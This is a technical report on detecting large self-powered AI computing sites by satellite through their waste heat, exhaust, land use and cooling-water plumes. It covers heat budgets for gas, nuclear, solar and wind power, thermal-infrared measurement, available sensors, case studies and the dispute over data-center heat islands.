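# Detecting large off-grid power generation and waste heat by satellite

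## The heat a self-powered training cluster must give off

Satellites can find and monitor sites that generate their own electricity by detecting heat, exhaust gases, light and the shapes of buildings and machinery. Energy analysts and intelligence services have long used these methods on power stations, gas flares and reactors. Large AI computing sites are a newer target. If governments agree to limit the training of the most advanced AI systems, each will want to check that the others have not built a very large computing site in a remote place. A site that never connects to a public grid does not appear in a utility's records, but it still has to burn fuel, run a reactor or cover a large area of land or sea, and it has to get rid of the heat.

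A training cluster is a large group of AI chips, in one building or several close together, linked by a fast network so that they can all work on the same model. The biggest sites under construction draw power on the scale of a gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts, which is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Analysts also rate clusters by computing capacity, usually in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would have the same peak performance. One H100 draws up to 700 watts, and about twice that with its share of the server, network and cooling, so 1 GW would run roughly 700,000 of them. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so 1 GW of them provides well over a million H100-equivalents. Power is therefore only a rough guide to computing capacity unless the type of chip is known.

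### Why data centers now make their own power

Most data centers buy electricity from the grid, but the wait to connect has become very long. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Michael Thomas, head of the market-research firm Cleanview, puts the wait in Virginia's main data-center district at up to seven years and the annual revenue of an AI data center at $10–12 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, a developer who gets power two years early can afford a very wasteful power plant.

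Many data center developers plan to generate their own power. In mid-2026, Thomas counted 59 US data centers with plans for about 90 GW of their own generation. Only about 2 GW of it was running, mostly from xAI's gas turbines near Memphis. By the autumn, Cleanview's count had reached more than 115 GW announced, 15.8 GW under construction and 4.9 GW running, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). The research firm BloombergNEF tracks projects worldwide. In March it counted 2 GW of on-site gas power operating at data centers and 114 GW planned, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). By November its list of gas plants proposed alongside data centers had grown to 181 GW, including 165 GW in the United States, but the list is not a forecast of what developers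 will build, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026).

Much of this capacity is not strictly off-grid. The industry calls it "behind the meter", a term for any generation on the customer's side of the utility's meter, including plants that only supply a site until its grid connection is ready. Off-grid power here means electricity generated at or near a site for its own use, without drawing on a public grid. According to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026), only a smaller subset of developers is trying to run large campuses mostly that way, and opposition from neighbours and worries about reliability have slowed them.

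The largest examples are in Texas. Amazon's GW Ranch, in remote Pecos County, would use 35 gas turbines to generate up to 7.65 GW, with no connection to the state grid at first, as Thomas reported in *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants* (2026). Its permit allows 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. In November the state gave the power supplier for OpenAI's Stargate Frontier campus a permit for 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2,582 megawatts (MW), according to Thomas's *Texas Clears the Way* (2026). None of these projects is secret, but they show what engineers install when they want a gigawatt quickly and cannot get it from the grid.

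### What exists at sea

Existing offshore data centers are small and tend to rely on a cable for power. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers in a sealed capsule on the seabed off Orkney for about two years. In 2023 a Chinese company lowered a first module to a depth of 30–40 metres off Hainan. Both drew their power through a submarine cable, according to *Computing at Sea* (Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar, 2026). A wind-powered underwater data center in Shanghai has a total capacity of 24 MW, according to *China completes construction of world's first wind-powered underwater data center* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025).

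Proposed designs are bigger. In August 2026 the ship-classification society ABS (2026) announced approval in principle for a 200 MW floating data center from the South Korean shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries. *Samsung Heavy Industries recruits Greek shipowner and Supermicro* (James, 2026) reports that the company's earlier 50 MW design could make its own electricity from liquefied natural gas in fuel cells. At the start of December, the two 50 MW units that Samsung Heavy hopes to sell in Texas had neither a tenant nor a signed contract, according to *Samsung Heavy Floating Data Center* (Voltgrid News, 2026). TechRadar reports that Samsung's American partner has promised 1.5 GW, but those barges would dock beside existing power stations. Seatrium's 30 MW barge, which Bureau Veritas describes in *Seatrium's Floating Data Center*, would lie at a jetty.

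Two proposals come closer to a self-powered cluster on the open sea. Atomarine's sales page, *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure*, shows six barges with a combined 450 MW, powered by a gas-turbine ship alongside and later by a marine reactor. Ocean 3, a wave-powered vessel from the American start-up Panthalassa, is much smaller. It has no anchor or cable, generates about 30 kW and sends its data by satellite, and a 200 kW successor is due in 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast*.

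So a gigawatt at sea would take five of Samsung's largest hulls, or about 5,000 of Panthalassa's next model. The Panthalassa fleet looks easier to hide, since no single vessel gives off much heat, but it is doubtful that it could train a large model. Thomas assumes that training has to happen in one place to keep delays short, while Chin and colleagues hold that training jobs tolerate delays of up to 100 milliseconds between nodes. That figure may suit links between whole sites, but chips that share a single training step normally exchange data in microseconds. A scattered fleet on satellite links seems much better suited to running finished models than to training new ones, so a hidden training cluster would most likely be one large installation, or a few.

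### The heat budget

We assume the facility uses 1 GW of electricity in total, including chips, cooling, pumps and lights. Chips store no energy and move nothing, so the electricity they use becomes heat, except for a negligible amount that leaves as light through optical fibres. Chin and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data center passes 85–90 MW to its cooling medium. The other 10–15 MW must also end up as heat, in transformers and power supplies and in the air around the buildings. The heat leaves at low temperatures. Water from liquid-cooled chips might leave the racks at 40–60 °C, and seawater cooling loops typically discharge water only 3–5 °C warmer than the surrounding sea.

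The power plant also gives off heat. If it turns a fraction η of its fuel's energy into electricity, it uses P/η of fuel to supply a load P and loses P/η − P as heat. The data center then turns P into heat as well, so all the fuel's energy, P/η, ends up as heat at the site. For a given load, the total depends only on the plant's efficiency. The type of plant determines where the heat comes out and how hot it is.

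A simple-cycle gas turbine burns gas, uses the hot combustion gases to drive a generator, and then sends them straight up the stack. At about 38% efficiency, generating 1 GW of electricity takes 2.6 GW of fuel. The plant loses the other 1.6 GW, nearly all of it in exhaust at roughly 500–600 °C. Nearly three tonnes of this exhaust leave the stacks every second. The data halls separately give off the remaining 1 GW at lukewarm temperatures.

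A combined-cycle plant uses the gas turbine's exhaust to heat a boiler and runs a second turbine on the steam. This raises efficiency to about 60%, so the same load takes 1.7 GW of fuel and the plant loses only 0.7 GW as heat. About 0.5 GW of that heat goes into the water or air that condenses the steam, and the rest leaves in stack gas that has cooled to around 100 °C. The site gives off a gigawatt less heat than it would with simple-cycle turbines, and its exhaust is much cooler.

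Reactors also run on steam, but at lower temperatures than a gas-fired boiler, and convert about 33% of their heat to electricity. Generating 1 GW of electricity takes 3 GW of heat from the core, and the other 2 GW goes to cooling. The data halls turn the electricity back into heat, so the site has to shed 3 GW in total, the most of the three plant types, and practically all of it is at low temperature.

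Carrying off low-temperature heat takes a great deal of water. If the discharge is 3–5 °C warmer than the surrounding sea, each gigawatt of heat requires some 50–80 cubic metres of seawater per second, about the average flow of the Thames as it reaches London. A reactor-powered cluster would need three times that. The discharge forms a patch of heated water around the outlet, called a warm-water plume. Cooling towers need far less water because they evaporate it, at about 0.4 tonnes a second per gigawatt. In cool, damp air the moisture condenses into a visible vapour plume. Dry coolers use fans and no water, so the signs to detect are warm air and a large bank of machinery.

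A gigawatt of heat is enormous for a building, but the midday sun delivers about as much to each square kilometre of ground under a clear sky, or 1,000 watts per square metre. Whether a sensor can distinguish this heat from its surroundings depends on how concentrated it is and how hot the site's exposed surfaces get, neither of which can be worked out from the total.

In practice, hurried developers end up at the wasteful end of this range. The most efficient turbines are sold out for years ahead, which forces builders to use less efficient equipment, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Newsroom America notes that few of the planned plants will be combined-cycle. Because turbines ordered now would not arrive until 2032, some developers are turning to boilers and steam turbines, according to *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power* (Robb, 2026). Such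 a plant is seldom more efficient than a reactor, and it moves most of the lost heat from the exhaust to the cooling system. A government that wanted to hide a cluster and could wait for its equipment would presumably choose combined-cycle turbines, which would reduce both the fuel deliveries and the hottest part of the trace.

### Solar and wind: no fuel heat, but a large area

Solar panels and wind turbines burn nothing, so a site that runs on them gives off only the 1 GW from the data center itself, but they need a lot of land. A solar farm in a sunny desert averages about a quarter of its rated output over the year, so a steady gigawatt takes about 4 GW of panels. At around 25 square kilometres per rated gigawatt, those panels cover 100 square kilometres, and the site also needs some 15 gigawatt-hours of batteries to supply power overnight. Short winter days and cloudy weeks push the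 real figure up. GW Ranch covers about 8,000 acres, or 32 square kilometres, for more than seven times the output, and its gas turbines will occupy a small part of that.

Chin and colleagues estimate that five 15 MW offshore wind turbines together average 30–41 MW, so averaging a gigawatt would take about 120 to 170 turbines. At a typical spacing of 5 MW per square kilometre, they would cover 360–500 square kilometres of sea, before any allowance for calm weather. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) gives land use and operators' inability to turn renewables up on demand as the two reasons they play a very small part in on-site supply. Both would also affect a clandestine builder.

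The table lists the traces each power source leaves when it supplies 1 GW of load. The land and stack figures are round engineering values, and individual plants vary considerably.

| Power source | Total heat at the site | Hot exhaust | Warm water | Vapour | Gases | Structures | Area of the power plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle gas turbines (38%) | 2.6 GW | Strong, 500–600 °C | Little | Little | Carbon dioxide, nitrogen oxides | Rows of turbines and stacks, gas pipeline or tanks | Well under 1 km² |
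| Combined-cycle gas (60%) | 1.7 GW | Weak, about 100 °C | About 0.5 GW if sea or river cools it | With cooling towers | Same gases, over a third less carbon dioxide | Turbine halls, tall boilers, condensers | Under 1 km² |
| Reactor (33%) | 3 GW | None | About 2 GW if sea or river cools it | Large, with cooling towers | No combustion gases | Reactor building, turbine hall, cooling works | About 1–3 km² |
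| Solar with batteries | 1 GW | None | None | None | None | Panels, battery containers | 100 km² or more |
| Offshore wind | 1 GW | None | None | None | None | 120–170 large turbines | 360–500 km² of sea |
| The data halls, whatever the source | 1 GW, included above | None | Up to 1 GW if the site uses sea or river water | With cooling towers | None | Long halls, fans or chillers | Not applicable |

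### Finding, recognising and watching a site

What a satellite system can do with these traces depends largely on its ground resolution and revisit time. Ground resolution is the width on the ground of one image pixel. The sharpest commercial cameras have a resolution of about 30 centimetres, enough to count turbines on trailers. The thermal sensors on the Landsat satellites, a long-running US programme, have pixels 100 metres across, and everything inside each pixel blends into a single reading. Revisit time is the interval between two chances to image the same place. It is 16 days for a single Landsat satellite, and cloud can stretch the wait for a clear image to months. Improving one property usually worsens the other, because a sensor that covers a wide strip on each pass comes back sooner but normally has coarser pixels.

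Three tasks also need separate names, because success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. Detection means finding something at a place where nobody had reported anything. For example, a thermal survey of the ocean might find a lasting warm patch where the charts show no platform. Detection across a whole country or ocean is called wide-area search.

To identify a detected site is to establish that it is an AI data center and not another industrial plant. Thirty-five gas turbines in the West Texas desert could instead serve the grid or a gas-export terminal. The purpose of the GW Ranch plant is known because Amazon confirmed it to Thomas.

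Satellites have a solid record of monitoring AI data centers whose locations are already known. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, a public database from a research institute, covers 75 sites on three continents with satellite images, power capacity and estimated computing capacity. In May 2026 Cleanview's analysts could count 18 of a planned 32 gas engines in place at a site in Ohio. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) includes an August image of a plant in West Jordan with four finished blocks of engines. The plant is one of the largest of its kind in operation, yet it was almost absent from the news. But Thomas writes that his team at Cleanview first identified projects through hundreds of permits, company filings and press releases, and then bought satellite images to check construction progress.

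## Measuring heat from orbit with thermal infrared

A government hiding a cluster would not publish the permits and filings that led Cleanview's analysts to most of their sites, but the cluster would still give off heat. Some satellites can measure the temperature of roofs, machinery and ground by day and by night. Their sensors record radiation, which analysts convert to a temperature in several steps, each of which adds some error.

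### From a warm roof to a temperature map

Every surface gives off infrared radiation. For a perfect emitter, Planck's law gives the amount at each wavelength:

B(λ, T) = (2hc² / λ⁵) / (exp(hc / λkT) − 1)

Here λ is the wavelength, T the temperature in kelvin (K), h Planck's constant, c the speed of light and k Boltzmann's constant. A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius, and 290 K is 17 °C. A surface at 290 K radiates most strongly near 10 micrometres. This is in the middle of the thermal infrared (about 8 to 14 micrometres), where clear air lets most of the radiation through. At 11 micrometres, close to Landsat's main thermal band, warming a surface from 290 to 291 K raises its radiation by about 1.6%.

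Real surfaces emit less thermal radiation than a perfect emitter at the same temperature, and the ratio between the two is the emissivity, ε. Water, plants, concrete and most paints have values above 0.9. Bare metal can fall below 0.2 and reflects the cold sky, so a shiny roof over a hot machine hall can look cold. In night images from an aircraft trial of the camera for SatVu's HotSat satellites, the dark objects were probably buildings with metal roofs, according to eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu*.

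The air absorbs part of the radiation on its way up and adds some of its own. What reaches the satellite is

L = τ [ε B(T) + (1 − ε) D] + U

where τ is the fraction that gets through the air, D is the sky's radiation falling on the surface and U is the air's own emission towards the satellite. Take a roof at 310 K with an emissivity of 0.95, under fairly humid air that lets 80% of the radiation through. With plausible values for D and U, the satellite receives as much radiation as a perfect emitter would give off at about 303 K. This is the roof's brightness temperature, and it is 7 K too low. Nearby ground at 300 K would have a brightness temperature of 295 K, so the air has also reduced a contrast of 10 K to 8 K.

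To recover T, software takes τ, D and U from a weather model, assumes an emissivity, solves for B(T) and inverts Planck's law. Doing this for every pixel produces a temperature map. *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026), a dataset for research on city heat, describes the Landsat version, which combines an atmospheric model with a separate program that marks cloudy pixels because they read colder than the ground beneath the clouds.

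Sensor noise, the random variation in the measurement itself, is small in the best instruments, at roughly 0.05 K on Landsat 8 and 9. The total error in a surface temperature is far larger, at about 3 K according to *HeatMat* (2026), which compares simulated city temperatures with a Landsat image of Detroit. Most of that error affects neighbouring pixels alike, so temperature differences within one image are more reliable than the temperatures themselves.

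The harder limit when searching for an unknown site is that ordinary ground varies in temperature. Dry soil, crops, rock and roads in the same image easily differ by several kelvin, so a pixel 1 K warmer than its neighbours is not enough to indicate an artificial heat source. A known site is easier to monitor because earlier images show what is normal there.

### Which sensors are in orbit

Public agencies' thermal sensors cover the world but, like Landsat's, have large pixels. *Downscaling land surface temperature data using edge detection and block-diagonal Gaussian process* (2026) gives a pixel size of 70 metres for ECOSTRESS, a NASA instrument whose extra thermal bands help separate temperature from emissivity. ECOSTRESS is on the International Space Station and passes over the same place about every four days, according to *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* (2026). The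 older ASTER instrument has 90-metre thermal pixels, and its image in NASA Earth Observatory's *Power Plant Monitoring* shows hot water from the Braidwood nuclear plant in Illinois spreading through the plant's cooling pond. Landsat's thermal images often come on a 30-metre grid, which makes them look sharper than they are.

SatVu, a London company, has by far the sharpest commercial thermal images, with 3.5-metre pixels. Its HotSat cameras work in the mid-wave infrared, at roughly 3 to 5 micrometres. HotSat-1 reached orbit in June 2023 and failed that December. Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* reports that HotSat-2 launched in March 2026, and SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reports that it entered commercial service at the end of June. HotSat-3 has returned its first images, according to SatNews' *SatVu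 Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026). SatVu plans eight satellites and eventually aims for 20 chances a day to image a site, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*.

Competitors have announced more than they have launched. Faleti (2026), in *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs*, reports that Hydrosat is planning a constellation called Osiris and a high-resolution programme, Nyktòs, for governments that want their own surveillance. Kuthunur (2026) describes an Indian start-up's plans in *India's SatLeo Labs wants to build a 'thermometer for Earth' in space*. Wildfire satellites are a separate group, with large pixels but frequent passes. nanosats.eu's *FOREST-3 Spacecraft* gives an expected revisit time of 30 minutes for the constellation that the German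 company OroraTech is building. Greece's four small fire satellites, launched in May 2026, carry both mid-wave and long-wave imagers, according to ESA's *Hellenic Fire System achieves first light* (2026).

| Sensor | Thermal ground resolution | Revisit time | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 (US) | 100 m | 16 days each, 8 days together | In orbit |
| ECOSTRESS (NASA) | 70 m | About 4 days, at changing hours | On the Space Station since 2018 |
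| ASTER (Japan and US) | 90 m | On request | In orbit since 1999; still taking thermal images: unconfirmed |
| MODIS (NASA) | 1 km | Daily or better | In orbit on two ageing satellites; current operation unconfirmed |
| VIIRS (US) | 375–750 m | Twice a day or better | In orbit |
| HotSat-1 (SatVu) | 3.5 m, mid-wave | None | Failed in December 2023 |
| HotSat-2 (SatVu) | 3.5 m, mid-wave | On request | In orbit, in commercial service |
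| HotSat-3 (SatVu) | 3.5 m class, mid-wave | On request | In orbit, first images released |
| First Hydrosat and constellr satellites | About 30–70 m | Days | Launched 2024–25; current operation unconfirmed |
| FOREST-3 and the Hellenic Fire System | About 200 m | Goal of 30 minutes for OroraTech's full constellation | Launched January 2025 and May 2026 |
| Osiris and Nyktòs (Hydrosat), SatLeo Labs | Varies | Not yet known | Planned; no launch confirmed |
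| TRISHNA (France and India) | About 60 m | About 3 days | Planned; no launch confirmed |
| LSTM (ESA), SBG thermal mission (NASA and Italy) | 50–60 m | A few days | In development |

No system in the table offers both small pixels and routine global coverage. The operators of a HotSat satellite have to know where to point it. Landsat routinely images the land without needing requests, but not the open ocean, and each of its thermal pixels covers as much ground as 800 HotSat pixels.

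### What a 100-metre pixel blends together

A pixel's reading is the area-weighted average of the radiation from everything inside it. If a hot object at temperature H fills a fraction f of the pixel and the rest is at background temperature G, then

B(pixel) = f B(H) + (1 − f) B(G)

Suppose a pixel is 100 metres across, the background is at 290 K, and ten square metres of solid surface are at 773 K (500 °C). The hot surface fills a thousandth of the pixel. At 11 micrometres it radiates about 20 times as strongly per square metre as the background, so the pixel's total radiation at that wavelength rises by 1.9% and its measured temperature rises by about 1 K. Cooling equipment only 10 K warmer than the background has the same effect if it covers a tenth of the pixel.

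The other cases in the table follow from the same formula, with equal emissivities and no loss in the air.

| Object in a 100 m pixel at 290 K | Rise in the reading at 11 micrometres |
|---|---|
| 10 m² of metal at 500 °C | 1.2 K |
| 30 m² of metal at 500 °C | 3.6 K |
| 10 m² of metal at 100 °C | 0.1 K |
| 1,000 m² of chillers, 10 K above background | 1.0 K |
| 1,000 m² of sunlit paving, 20 K above background | 2.2 K |

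The last row is a problem for searching this way, because a small car park produces a bigger rise than either a hot stack opening or a bank of chillers. The third row represents a combined-cycle plant, whose stacks are nearly invisible.

Very hot objects are easier to detect at shorter wavelengths. At 4 micrometres, a surface at 500 °C radiates more than 2,000 times as strongly as one at 290 K, and ten square metres of the hotter surface would raise the reading of a 100-metre pixel by about 30 K. Wildfire sensors and catalogues of sub-pixel hot spots depend on this effect. But surfaces also reflect a good deal of sunlight at 4 micrometres, which makes warm objects harder to measure by day.

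Smaller pixels make both hot and lukewarm objects easier to detect. A 3.5-metre pixel covers about 12 square metres, so the hot metal would nearly fill it, and a row of chillers would cover many pixels at its full 10 K contrast. SmallSat News (2023) reported that HotSat-1's sensitivity was better than 2 °C. That is far worse than Landsat's, but enough to detect a 10 K contrast.

### Why most of the heat does not show

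These calculations assume hot solids, but a gas turbine's exhaust radiates very differently. Hot metal emits across the whole infrared, while the hot carbon dioxide and water vapour in exhaust emit mainly in narrow bands, where the same gases in the atmosphere absorb strongly. Thermal sensors measure between these bands, where the air is clear, but hot exhaust is also nearly transparent there and so emits little. The exhaust also mixes with cool air within a few stack widths of the outlet. The strongest signal from a running turbine is therefore likely to come from any bare ductwork and the hot inside of the stack, which is visible only when the satellite is nearly overhead.

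Dry coolers have a similar weakness. Arizona State University researchers measured the air leaving data center condensers at 14–25 °F (8–14 °C) above the surrounding air (ASU News, *Turning down the heat from data centers*, 2026). Air heated by 10 K and blown upwards at 3 metres per second carries away about 36 kilowatts per square metre, while the warm equipment radiates only about 55 watts per square metre more than it would at the temperature of its surroundings. Less than 0.2% of the heat therefore leaves as extra radiation that a satellite might pick up. Changing the fan speed also changes the temperature without changing the load, so surface temperature is not a direct measure of a site's power use.

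Evaporative cooling hides heat even better. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 megajoules and need not raise its temperature. A wet cooling tower can remove hundreds of megawatts of heat while its surfaces and outgoing air stay at 25–35 °C, which in summer is cooler than the sunlit gravel around it. The vapour releases this heat when it condenses, which may happen far downwind. If the plume is dense enough to block the view, the satellite measures the temperature of the droplets, which is close to that of the surrounding air.

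Wet cooling would therefore further reduce the thermal signature of a hidden combined-cycle plant, though the vapour plume might reveal the site in an ordinary photograph. Cooling with river water or seawater moves the heat into the water, where detecting it requires other measurements.

### Power plants in Tampa Bay and a bitcoin mine in Texas

Okwen, Pu and Cunningham (2011), in *Remote Sensing of Temperature Variations Around Major Power Plants*, used Landsat images of the Tampa Bay region of Florida from one date in January 2007 and two in April 2007. They measured how surface temperature changed with distance from four large fossil-fuelled power plants. The temperature was highest at the plants, by up to 10 °C, and fell to the regional average within 1.2–2.0 kilometres.

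Older Landsat sensors could pick out big power stations quite clearly, but the researchers already knew where to look and had data from only three dates. Power stations also consist largely of dark roofs, paving and sometimes coal heaps, which the sun heats whether or not the plant is running. Comparing the plants with an idle one, or with a similar industrial estate, would have shown how much of the 10 °C came from burning fuel.

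The bitcoin mine that SatVu imaged in Rockdale, Texas, is closer to an AI cluster, because it is also a data center full of specialised chips and turns its electricity into heat in the same way. According to SatVu (2025), the image shows separate warm areas at rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and shows which parts of the site were running. The company did not name the mine. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Rockdale is home to the 700-megawatt Riot Platforms mine, thought to be the largest in the US.

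This is a vendor's account of its own product. SatVu published no temperatures and no comparison with the mine's power use. It described the activity in the image as near-real-time, but Payload confirmed that the image came from HotSat-1, so it was two years old. The basic claim is still plausible, because running chillers should stand out from ones that are off at 3.5-metre resolution. Bitcoin mines in Texas often shut down for a few hours when electricity is expensive, so comparing images from before and during a shutdown would be a good test.

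HotSat-2's first images add a little more evidence. In *First light, real insight* (2026), SatVu says it imaged a Cuban refinery in operation on 25 April, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. This is useful evidence that SatVu can tell whether a plant is running, although it released the image in May, after the announcement. SatVu also says that the Gorgon gas-export plant in Australia was running at 50% of capacity, but doesn't explain how it got the figure or whether the operator's records agree. All these sites were well known before SatVu imaged them, and a thermal image of Rockdale would look much the same if the chips there were training a language model.

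### The dispute over "data heat islands"

In March 2026, *The data heat island effect* appeared to show that satellites could detect the heat of data centers with pixels far larger than Landsat's. Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues (2026) matched 20 years of MODIS surface temperatures on a 500-metre grid to the locations of more than 8,000 data centers outside dense cities. For each site, they subtracted the average temperature of the preceding months, usually five years' worth, from the temperature around the time it opened. Surface temperature rose by 2.07 °C on average, with a range of 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The rise was still 1 °C 4.5 kilometres away and was detectable up to 10 kilometres away.

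Waste heat almost certainly did not cause this warming. If it had, a coarse global survey might be able to find undeclared sites. In a rebuttal, the blogger Andy Masley argued that the study had mostly measured new roofs and paving, which on a sunny day are at least 20 °C hotter than grass. By the mixed-pixel arithmetic, 2.5 hectares of such surfaces in a 500-metre pixel produce the average rise of 2 °C, and about 11 hectares produce 9 °C. The wider warming would then come from the roads, warehouses and substations that tend to be built near data centers.

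Masley also calculated that if all the heat from a 100 MW data center reached the ground within 1.6 kilometres, it would supply 12.5 watts per square metre. Keeping the ground 1.5 °C warmer takes at least 15 watts per square metre. Since nearly all the heat rises or blows away, he estimated that waste heat explains 1–3% of the effect. Judge (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, written for the Uptime Institute, an industry body with an interest in the answer. He noted that most of the sites were smaller, at 10–20 MW.

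The rebuttal is weakest on timing. In the study's graphs, the temperature jumps when a data center opens, whereas construction should warm the site gradually. Masley first suggested that builders add roofs and car parks last, then dropped the idea after readers objected and called the graph a mystery. But waste heat does not explain the jump either, since operators fill data centers with servers over months or years. No site came out cooler, which is also odd because ordinary weather should have produced many temperature drops across thousands of monthly readings. This suggests a problem in the data processing.

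The Arizona State measurements are better evidence of how the heat itself affects its surroundings. From June to October 2025, the team drove cars with fast temperature sensors upwind and downwind of four Phoenix sites of 36 to 169 MW. Air downwind was 1.3–1.6 °F (0.7–0.9 °C) warmer on average and at most 4 °F (2.2 °C) warmer. The team could detect the effect up to about 500 metres away, a twentieth of the distance Marinoni and colleagues reported. These are air temperatures, which satellites do not measure directly.

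None of this shows how much a gigawatt site would warm the ground, because almost every data center in the dispute is far smaller. Masley's estimate, scaled up tenfold, implies that heat from the data halls alone would warm the ground within 1.6 kilometres by 0.2–0.5 °C. Judge expects on-site turbines to add to the heat. Even the combined warming would be hard to separate from the effect of clearing and paving the land. A student team at Virginia Tech has since compared surface temperatures next to data centers with those in rings further out, before and after the centers opened. This removes the effect of regional weather and climate trends. Removing the effect of the buildings as well would require a comparison with new warehouses of the same size.

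### Sun, seasons and cloud

A single daytime image proves little, mainly because the sun heats buildings too. Landsat passes in mid-morning, when roofs are already warm. Night images are much better, because the sun's heat fades while the machines keep running. ECOSTRESS passes at different hours as the Space Station's orbit shifts, and HotSat can image at any hour, but Landsat collects night images only on request. Even at night, thick concrete and ponds release heat stored during the day. In eoPortal's night images, small lakes are among the brightest features.

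Seasonal changes in background temperature can be larger than the signal. The background around Tampa Bay was 17 °C in January and 29 °C in April, so comparing different months would be worthless without a correction. Cold weather usually helps the analyst because the ground is colder, the air is drier, and some cooling systems release their heat through dry coils instead of evaporating water. A large roof that stays warm through winter nights is a much stronger sign of waste heat than one that is hot at noon in July. Analysts have also looked for warm roofs in Landsat images of uranium-enrichment plants.

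Cloud blocks thermal infrared completely. If each pass independently has a probability q of being cloudy, the chance of at least one clear view in n passes is 1 − qⁿ. Clouds cover about two-thirds of the Earth at any moment, so 67% is a reasonable middle value for q. The 30% and 85% in the table are assumptions for a desert and a stormy high-latitude coast.

| Chance that a pass is cloudy | Clear view in 3 passes | Clear view in 6 passes | Passes needed for 95% |
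|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 99.9% | 3 |
| 67% | 70% | 91% | 8 |
| 85% | 39% | 62% | 19 |

With both Landsats passing every eight days in total, the last column means roughly three weeks, two months and five months.

Those estimated waits are too short because passes are not independent. Cloudy weather lasts for days and rainy seasons for months. Suppose a place is cloudy 95% of the time for half the year and 39% of the time for the other half, which averages 67%. Six passes in the cloudier half then have a 26% chance of at least one clear view, not the 91% implied by the average. Over six passes starting on a random date, the chance is about 63%. Variation of this kind always makes the simple formula overestimate the chance of a clear view.

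Landsat also passes at the same local time on every visit, so regular morning fog may hide a coast on nearly all of them. Sensors that pass at other hours can help, but not always. On 30 July 2023, Landsat 9 and ECOSTRESS mapped surface temperatures in Prince George's County, Maryland, a few hours apart, and NASA notes that clouds had probably formed over parts of the county by the time of the second.

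## Warm water from cooling systems

A cluster on a ship, a platform or the seabed would almost certainly release its heat into the sea. It has little room for dry coolers and no fresh water to evaporate, and a cubic metre of seawater absorbs as much heat per degree of warming as about 3,400 cubic metres of air. Many coastal power stations are also cooled with seawater, and their warm-water plumes are the best available guide to what a satellite would see.

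In once-through cooling, pumps draw water from the sea or a river, pass it through condensers or heat exchangers and return it a few minutes later, several degrees warmer. A plant with a cooling pond recirculates the same water, which loses its heat to the air at the pond's surface. An underwater or floating site can also keep the seawater outside and use a closed loop of coolant to carry heat to tubes or hull plates, where the passing seawater removes it. Covert Shores' *China deploys world's first proper Offshore Data Centre* reports that the underwater data center off Shanghai circulates a refrigerant without pumps. MERICS's *China commercializing energy efficient underwater data centers* reports that the one off Hainan pumps seawater through radiators on the back of its server racks.

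### How big a plume 2 GW would make

A site that puts 2 GW of waste heat into the sea would discharge about as much as an ordinary 1 GW nuclear power station, so satellite observations of real plants can show whether such a discharge is detectable.

A cubic metre of water absorbs about 4.2 megajoules for each kelvin of warming. If the cooling system warms the water by 10 K, the flow has to be

2 × 10⁹ W / (4.2 × 10⁶ J/m³K × 10 K) ≈ 48 m³/s

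British practice in the mid-1980s was almost the same. Rodgers's *Remote Sensing of Power Station Thermal Discharges* gives a cooling water flow of 50 cubic metres a second, warmed by about 10 °C, for a station generating 1,000 MW.

The sea then has to pass the heat on to the air. Warmer water evaporates faster, radiates more and heats the air above it, which together remove about 40 watts per square metre for each kelvin above the natural temperature. (The figure varies from perhaps 20 in calm, cold weather to 60 in warm, windy weather.) If all the heat leaves this way, the plume's area A and its mean excess temperature ΔT must satisfy

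A × ΔT = 2 × 10⁹ W / 40 W/m²K = 50 km² K

The heat balance determines only the product of the plume's area and its temperature rise above the surrounding water. The plume could cover 10 square kilometres at 5 K above its surroundings, which Landsat would detect easily, or 100 square kilometres at 0.5 K, which would be very hard to tell from natural variation.

How much the water warms also depends on mixing. If a current of speed u carries the heat away in a layer of width w and depth h, the layer warms by P / (ρc × u × w × h), where P is the heat released and ρc is the 4.2 megajoules above. The last two rows of the table assume a current of half a metre per second and a plume 200 metres wide.

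| | 2 GW | 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Water flow for a 10 K rise | 48 m³/s | 2.4 m³/s |
| Area × mean excess temperature | 50 km² K | 2.5 km² K |
| Area if the mean excess is 1.5 K | 33 km² | 1.7 km² |
| Excess if the heat stays in the top 2 m | 2.4 K | 0.12 K |
| Excess if it mixes down to 10 m | 0.5 K | 0.02 K |

A 100 MW plume would start narrower than 200 metres, so the water beside the outlet would be warmer than the table suggests, but only across a few Landsat pixels.

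Rodgers divides the heat around a coastal power station into a distinct plume and a faint background. The plume is typically 0.25 by 1.5 kilometres, is up to 8 °C warmer than the surrounding sea, and changes within about six hours as the tide turns. The background is heat left over from days of tides. It covers about 2 by 15 kilometres and is less than 2 °C warmer than the surrounding sea. By these figures, the plume accounts for at most 3 of the 50 km² K, so nearly all the heat reaches the air from water that is only slightly warm. The sun alone produces temperature differences of up to 4 °C along the same coast.

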